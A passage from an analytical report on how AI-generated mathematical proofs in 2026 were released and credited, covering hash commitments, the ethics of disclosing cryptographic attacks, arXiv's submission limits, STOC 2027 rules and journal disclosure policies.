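In Persiflage's *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), Calegari objected to a different aspect of the decision. He thought the announcement implied an endorsement by Vakil, who is president of the American Mathematical Society, though he didn't object to Masullo posting a proof. He also complained that the announcement had encouraged the press to describe a battle between humans and machines. Vakil had been careful to call the work a "proposed proof" and to ask people to check it, but he also wrote that it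 was looking good so far, and many readers would give that more weight coming from him than from Masullo.

### Whether rivalry shortened the checking

The five histories differ in how much anyone outside the company had read before the release.

| Result | First public step | Outside expert reading | Formal proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance | Announcement and paper, May 20 | Before the announcement or very soon after | Probably later |
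| Navier–Stokes | Press call, September 8 | After the release | Completed two days earlier |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | Papers, late October | OpenAI involved experts beforehand | Released with the papers |
| Matrix multiplication | Faster method, October | Others re-proved it after the release | Exact exponent formalized in November |
| Riemann hypothesis | Note and code, November 20 | After the release | Released first, certified a day later |

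Formal proof has made most of the delay for checking correctness unnecessary. Wiles and his referees needed months to find and repair the gap in his proof, but Lean would have rejected the faulty step. OpenAI and Alpöge could release their proofs almost at once without asking anyone to take their correctness on trust.

Competition left less time for the work that Lean cannot do. The clearest evidence is that Buckmaster blamed outside pressure for papers he considered unfit to read, and that Vakil decided in an afternoon to give up a year of planned polishing. It is harder to tell how much competition influenced OpenAI, because the company also wanted to demonstrate a new model. But only credit and publicity depended on releasing the result on September 8, and another two weeks would have given experts time to compare the written proof with the code.

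A company could keep most of the benefit of a fast release by posting the formal proof immediately and delaying the press announcement until it has a text that specialists can read. The student would know at once that the problem was solved. The company would have a public date for its claim, and experts could help with the explanation. This approach would work better for the hundreds of less famous results, since journalists would notice a proof of the Riemann hypothesis even without an announcement.

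### Hash commitment

A mathematician who wants to take time over a paper needs a way to show that it existed before a rival's. One method is a hash commitment, which means publishing a short fingerprint of a file now and the file itself later. A program called a hash function computes the fingerprint. A common one, SHA-256, turns a file of any length into 64 characters. Even a small change to the file produces a completely different fingerprint. For example, the fingerprint of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3.

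The author would proceed as follows:

1. Put the proof in its current state into a single file, and add a long string of random characters.
2. Run SHA-256 on the file and keep an exact copy, since changing even one comma would alter the fingerprint.
3. Publish the 64 characters somewhere that records the date reliably and that the author cannot edit afterward.
4. Continue to check and improve the proof in private.
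5. Publish the original file when the work is ready, along with the improved version.

Anyone can then run SHA-256 on the original file and compare the result with the published fingerprint. If they match, the author must have had the file on the earlier date. There are about 10⁷⁷ possible fingerprints, and nobody knows a practical way to construct another file that matches a published one. Readers also can't work backward from the fingerprint to the proof.

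The random characters matter when the content is easy to guess. If someone committed to a value for the exponent of matrix multiplication by hashing only the text "9/4", a rival could hash "2", "9/4" and a few thousand other candidates and see which one matched. With 32 random characters in the file, the rival would have to guess those as well.

Sutherland uses the same tool for a different purpose. His page lists the SHA-256 fingerprint of the exported Riemann proof, a file of more than 61 billion bytes, so that people who download it can confirm they have the copy he checked. The fingerprint is not a commitment, because the file was already public.

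First Proof's organizers encrypted their answers instead. An encrypted file works much like a commitment if its authors publish it at the start and release the key later. Unlike a commitment, the file contains the whole text, and readers already have a copy, so the authors cannot lose or withhold the text once the key is out.

A fingerprint shows only that someone possessed a file by a certain date. The file may contain a false proof, or a correct one that its owner copied from a colleague. Someone could also publish the fingerprints of 50 attempted proofs and later reveal only the one that turned out to be right. Mathematicians could discourage this by crediting only people who release all their fingerprinted files within a fixed time. Those releases would also show how often a company's model had failed.

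Commitments could have reduced the damage in two of the disputes. Buckmaster and Alpöge could have published a fingerprint of their Lean files on August 22, without naming the problem, and then talked to OpenAI with less fear of losing credit for their existing work. The fingerprint would not have stopped OpenAI from trying Navier–Stokes. Masullo could have published a fingerprint of his draft when he first gave it to Conrad, and Vakil would then have had less reason to rush to publish it. Such a record protects a careful author only if other mathematicians agree to count it when assigning credit, and even then a famous theorem will usually be associated with whoever proved it publicly first.

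OpenAI could also have published a cryptographic commitment to its agents' logs on September 5. If it later released the logs, outsiders could confirm that nobody had edited them during the dispute, though they would still have to trust that the logs were complete on that day.

The student gains little from this. An anonymous fingerprint doesn't tell them that their problem is solved, and one labeled with the problem's name is the same as announcing that a proof exists. Commitments should therefore be short. They are a reasonable way to protect two weeks of careful checking, but they could make it easier for a company to withhold a result for two years and still demand the credit.

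### The comparison with software flaws

Staged disclosure is well established in computer security. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker privately, and they agree on a publication date, often about 90 days away. The maker uses the time to write and distribute a fix. Users can install it before attackers can read the details, and the researcher still gets the credit.

Most theorems have no equivalent of the repair. The unit distance conjecture is false, but that puts nobody in danger, and no company can fix it. A 90-day delay would protect no one, and people working on the conjecture would lose three months. The only good reasons to wait are to check the proof, find its sources and explain it, and they no longer apply once that work is finished.

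The comparison works much better for a result that weakens cryptography. Encryption depends on mathematical problems that nobody can solve quickly, and companies have begun to test their models on such problems. One of the ten results that OpenAI released in August was in lattice cryptography, the field behind the newest encryption standards. If a model found a fast way to solve the lattice problems that protect bank transfers and private messages, posting the algorithm would help attackers at once. A formal proof would help them further by assuring them that the algorithm worked.

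In that case the laboratory should first find out whether the attack is practical. Many new algorithms are faster only for inputs far larger than any computer will handle, as with the 3SUM result, and these are safe to publish. If the attack works on real keys, the laboratory should tell the bodies that set encryption standards and the makers of the most widely used software, and keep the method confidential while those groups prepare replacements.

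Even here the delay works less well than for a software flaw. Replacing an encryption standard takes years, not 90 days, and the laboratory would have to tell so many organizations that the secret would probably leak. A rival with a similar model might find the same attack in the meantime. New encryption also cannot protect messages that someone has already recorded and can decrypt later.

The laboratory might therefore have to announce that an attack exists while withholding the method, the option that serves the doctoral student worst. The announcement would give everyone a reason to change their encryption, but it would also prompt other people to search for the method. The laboratory could support its claim without publishing the algorithm by breaking test keys created by independent experts. Users could then start moving to a different system before the proof appeared, without having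 to take the laboratory's word that the attack was real.

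## The rules of repositories, journals and conferences

AGMAI can only ask companies to release their proofs responsibly. Repositories, journals and conferences have more power, because they can refuse a paper or set conditions for accepting it. University departments can also influence authors by deciding what counts in hiring and promotion.

| Body | What it can do |
|---|---|
| Repository | Refuse papers, limit how many a person submits, suspend authors |
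| Journal | Refuse or retract papers, require human authors and disclosure of AI use |
| Conference | Do the same for its submissions, and require authors to explain their work |
| University department | Give or withhold credit in hiring and promotion |
| Professional society | Set rules for its own journals and conferences, recommend norms to everyone else |

### arXiv's rules on AI-generated papers

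arXiv lets authors use AI but requires them to report any significant use of it. They may not list an AI tool as an author, and everyone who signs a paper takes full responsibility for its contents, however they produced them. The policy does not ask authors to declare that they have read or understood the proof. A person could therefore disclose that a model wrote a proof, sign it unread and break no explicit rule, though they would have to answer for any mistakes.

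arXiv tightened its other rules four times in about a year, according to Gault (2026), a reporter for 404 Media:

- **Late 2025:** It stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science unless they had already passed peer review.
- **January 2026:** It stopped treating an academic email address as sufficient qualification for new authors.
- **May 2026:** It announced a one-year ban for authors who submit unchecked AI output.
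- **October 2026:** It limited everyone to two new submissions a month.

The January change concerns endorsement, arXiv's way of confirming that a new author belongs to the research community. According to arXiv's page *Math Endorsement*, people may now qualify automatically in mathematics if they have an institutional email address and have co-authored a paper on the site. Otherwise they need an established arXiv author to endorse them, preferably one who knows them personally and works in the same area. An endorser does not certify that the paper is correct.

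arXiv's ban lasts a year, after which a peer-reviewed venue must accept an author's new papers before arXiv will. The ban applies only when the evidence that authors did not check a model's output is beyond dispute. CERN Courier (2026) gives the examples of citations to papers that do not exist and leftover comments from the model. 404 Media reported that Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told authors that if they had plainly not checked a model's output, "we can't trust anything in the paper". But a paper with correct references and no leftover comments gives arXiv no such evidence, even if the proof is wrong and nobody has read it.

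*Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) presents the October limit as a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. The site received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier, and staff and moderators had to handle almost 9,000 support requests. Dietterich said a small share of authors were taking up so much of the moderators' time that other people's papers could wait days or weeks.

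The limit covers all subjects together and includes rejected papers, as the Mathstodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) pointed out. It does not include papers that a co-author submits, so the blogger telescoper (2026) expected large collaborations to take turns submitting. Avasthi (2026) objected that volunteers' spare time now determines how much science enters the record each month. She is right that the limit applies regardless of a paper's quality, but a mathematician with three good results usually has to hold one back for only a few weeks, and without a limit the moderators' backlog could delay everyone.

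So far the limit has not reduced total submissions. arXiv received a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). At two submissions each, that takes at least 21,076 people. The rule can stop one person from submitting large numbers of papers, but it does little about thousands of people who each submit one or two.

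### Whether a company could post hundreds of unread proofs

A company can put a few unread proofs on arXiv, but not hundreds at once. At two papers a month, one OpenAI employee would have needed 361 months, or about 30 years, to submit all 722 October manuscripts. Posting them within one month would have taken 361 people, each with an endorsement in the right subject. arXiv can also ask authors to combine similar papers, but even with one paper for each of the 372 problems, the company would have needed 186 submitters.

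The limit took effect five days before the release, which may be why OpenAI used GitHub. GitHub also let the company keep the papers and Lean code together and revise them without waiting for a moderator. Easy revision may have mattered because mathematicians advising OpenAI had called the release "the beginning, not the completion" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI maths release*). These reasons are inferences. OpenAI said it was still looking for a suitable repository run by mathematicians, but that does not explain why it chose GitHub in the meantime.

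The limit is a weak reason for leaving out arXiv altogether. Ten endorsed employees could have posted the 20 most important papers there on October 6, which would have given those papers a record that OpenAI could not delete.

### The STOC 2027 rules

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) is a leading conference in theoretical computer science, a field in which researchers publish much of their best work at conferences. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, its 99-member program committee worried that people could now use AI to solve important open problems without understanding them. The committee adopted these rules as experiments for the 2027 meeting:

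- Nobody may be an author of more than five submissions.
- All authors must be human, and reviewers can see their names.
- The organizers publish every submission, whether or not they accept it.
- An author must explain the paper in a video of 20 to 30 minutes.
- Authors and reviewers may both use AI, but should disclose how they used it.

The committee is publishing authors' names partly because it wants them to stand behind their work. Making the papers public should discourage unfinished drafts, and it lets reviewers give a paper to an AI model without breaching confidentiality. STOC's *Call for Papers* originally required authors to post each paper on arXiv too. After October 1, an author with five papers could not have posted them all in one month without help from co-authors, which may be why the organizers decided to post the papers themselves.

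STOC received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years and expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027. The public list it published in November has 1,665, more than twice the earlier number. If every paper needs three reviews, that is about 50 per committee member, although outside reviewers will do some of them. Submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, also grew despite limits on individuals, rising from 20,000 to 60,000. ICLR allowed 20 papers per author and only one for newcomers. Both conferences might have received more papers without limits.

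The video tests whether the authors know why the problem matters and how the proof works. A Lean file gives no evidence of either. STOC asks authors to explain the problem and its context, the main ideas of the proof, and how they overcame the difficulties. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper because of a poor talk alone, without considering its technical merits, so a paper with a flawless formal proof could be rejected. That is reasonable for a conference, where people come to learn from the speakers, but it would be a bad rule for a repository.

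An author who does not understand a proof may still be able to meet the video requirement. The speaker has to be a visible human author, but AI can prepare the slides and organize the talk, and the author could memorize the script. Reviewers do not have to watch the video, and they cannot ask questions during a recording. A ten-minute live conversation would be much harder to fake. Holding one for each of the 1,665 papers would take about 278 hours, or less than three hours per committee member, not counting the time to arrange the calls. The committee could reduce that time by calling only the authors it had doubts about.

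STOC will not announce its decisions until February 2027, so it is too early to tell whether the videos help. In August, Feige (2026) had already proposed a broader change, sorting conference submissions into tracks, in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*. He observed that work done almost entirely by AI was increasingly often as good as papers at major conferences.

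### What journals and societies require

Etingof (2026) reports in *Use of AI in mathematical research* that many mathematics journals require authors to disclose creative use of AI, and many refuse to list a model as a co-author. The Annals of Mathematics, for instance, accepts only human authors. Etingof explains that a model cannot take responsibility for a paper's correctness or originality. He advises students to go beyond disclosure by rewriting any AI-generated argument in their own way and being able to explain every step on the spot.

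Disclosure policies depend on authors' honesty, because an editor cannot detect a model's help in a proof that the author has rewritten. Individuals have partly taken on the job of reminding authors to disclose AI use. In *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, De Bie (2026) describes opening every new arXiv paper in two areas of mathematics over five days in September, recording what each one disclosed about AI, and writing politely to some authors about reporting their methods properly.

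Vague disclosures of AI use do not help readers much. *On AI Disclosures* (Kretschmer, 2026) argues that journals and conferences urgently need to require detailed ones. It opens with an example in which Kretschmer names the model he used, states that he wrote all the text himself, and lists the model's tasks, which included checking facts, preparing the bibliography and finding words when he could remember only their definitions. A similar note on a proof could identify which steps came from a model and which of those a person had checked.

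Professional societies have direct authority only over their own publications and meetings. Authors have to follow STOC's rules because the executive committee of SIGACT, the computer science society behind the conference, approved them. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed the Leiden Declaration, but that does not oblige any journal to adopt the declaration's recommendations. In *Shaping the Future of Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Commelin, Jamnik and colleagues (2026) call for societies to maintain a statement of principles on matters such as citation, disclosure and the licensing of preprints. They do not intend the statement to be binding, but journals could adopt its principles as binding rules.

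### The Harvard summit on credit

Universities could reduce the incentive to rush out proofs by changing what they reward. Mathematicians who met at Harvard on October 22 and 23, 2026, recommended moving away from giving most of the credit to whoever proves a result first, especially when AI tools can produce the argument with little work. Harvard CMSA would give more credit to explanations, new questions, formalization and turning verified AI-generated proofs into readable mathematics. Job applications could include explanatory videos or statements about communication.

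The summit also wanted departments to value independent proofs and partial progress even when AI-generated work overlaps with them. A doctoral student whose problem a company solves first could then still get credit for the expertise in the thesis. This would work only if hiring committees read the thesis, which takes longer than counting theorems. Rewarding explanations may also become harder as models get better at writing them.

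The group was less demanding than Riehl on formal proof. It recommended that formal proofs supplement existing practice and that subject experts guide how reusable libraries are built. For papers with many contributors, it suggested stating who did the analysis, checking and writing, as laboratory scientists do. If a paper does not separate these roles, its authors should together understand it in detail and take responsibility for its claims. Harvard CMSA states that neither formal nor AI-based checking replaces that responsibility, so a team could not sign an unread proof just because Lean had accepted it.

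### Repositories outside company control

Others besides AGMAI want a repository that no AI company controls. Commelin and colleagues want mathematicians to build infrastructure with open-source code, transparent decisions and community oversight. The Harvard group recommended connected, curated repositories, and counted sites for AI-generated results among the useful new places to publish.

By December 2026 several sites met some of these needs. arXiv, which became an independent nonprofit in July after 25 years at Cornell University, keeps a permanent record of every version. However, it does not host readers' comments or label how far anyone has checked a proof, and its monthly limit rules out a large release. Hexagon, where Anthropic posted its 3-SAT paper, has status labels.

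ProofForum, which Trombetti developed with friends and colleagues in about a month, puts more emphasis on discussion. He wanted a place to sort out who contributed what to an AI-generated proof, since one person may choose the problem and guide the model before others examine the result. Comments would be especially useful for such proofs, because a public note beside the paper about a gap can save later readers from having to find it themselves.

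A new site still needs people to do this work. Even with excellent software, a repository with few expert readers would collect proofs faster than they could comment on them, and arXiv already has trouble finding enough moderators for much lighter checks. The funding that AGMAI wants from companies could pay for some of that reading.

### An expert, an amateur and a company

The same rules have very different effects on an expert who uses AI to prove a theorem, an amateur who gets a proof from a model, and a company with 722 AI-generated proofs to release.

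| Submitter | arXiv | STOC 2027 | Way around the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Two papers a month, with AI use disclosed | Up to five papers, each with a video | Have co-authors submit extra papers, or conceal the use of AI |
| Amateur | Needs an endorsement | Can submit, but has to explain the proof on video | Post the proof elsewhere, or memorize a script |
| Company | Needs 361 submitters to post everything in one month | Needs at least 145 human authors and 722 videos | Publish on its own site |

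Honest experts can easily follow these rules. Disclosing AI use takes a few sentences, and someone who understands the theorem can record a talk about it in an afternoon. But an expert can just as easily hide the use of AI, because nobody can tell where the ideas came from.

The endorsement rule stops many amateurs, including some who are right. Suppose a retired engineer has a correct proof of an open problem but knows no mathematicians. The engineer cannot post it in arXiv's mathematics section until an established author agrees to endorse them. Someone with a wrong proof may be able to post it right away if a former professor endorses them. Endorsement depends on a person's connections to the field, which are only a rough guide to the proof's quality. A Lean file would help the engineer, since a potential endorser could check the formal statement without reading the whole argument. STOC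 requires no endorsement, but reviewers may reject a correct paper if the engineer cannot explain the proof in the video.

A company can ignore all these rules if it only wants people to see its results. It doesn't need a university job, and an arXiv ban would not stop it from posting proofs on its own website or GitHub. The rules matter only when it wants something that mathematicians control, such as a place in a journal, a conference talk or an expert's endorsement. OpenAI does not intend to claim the Clay prize, so mathematicians can't use even that to influence it. For a few important results, a company can satisfy the rules by finding authors who understand the proof, as Anthropic did with the 3SUM paper, and still put hundreds of other results on GitHub, where none of these rules apply.
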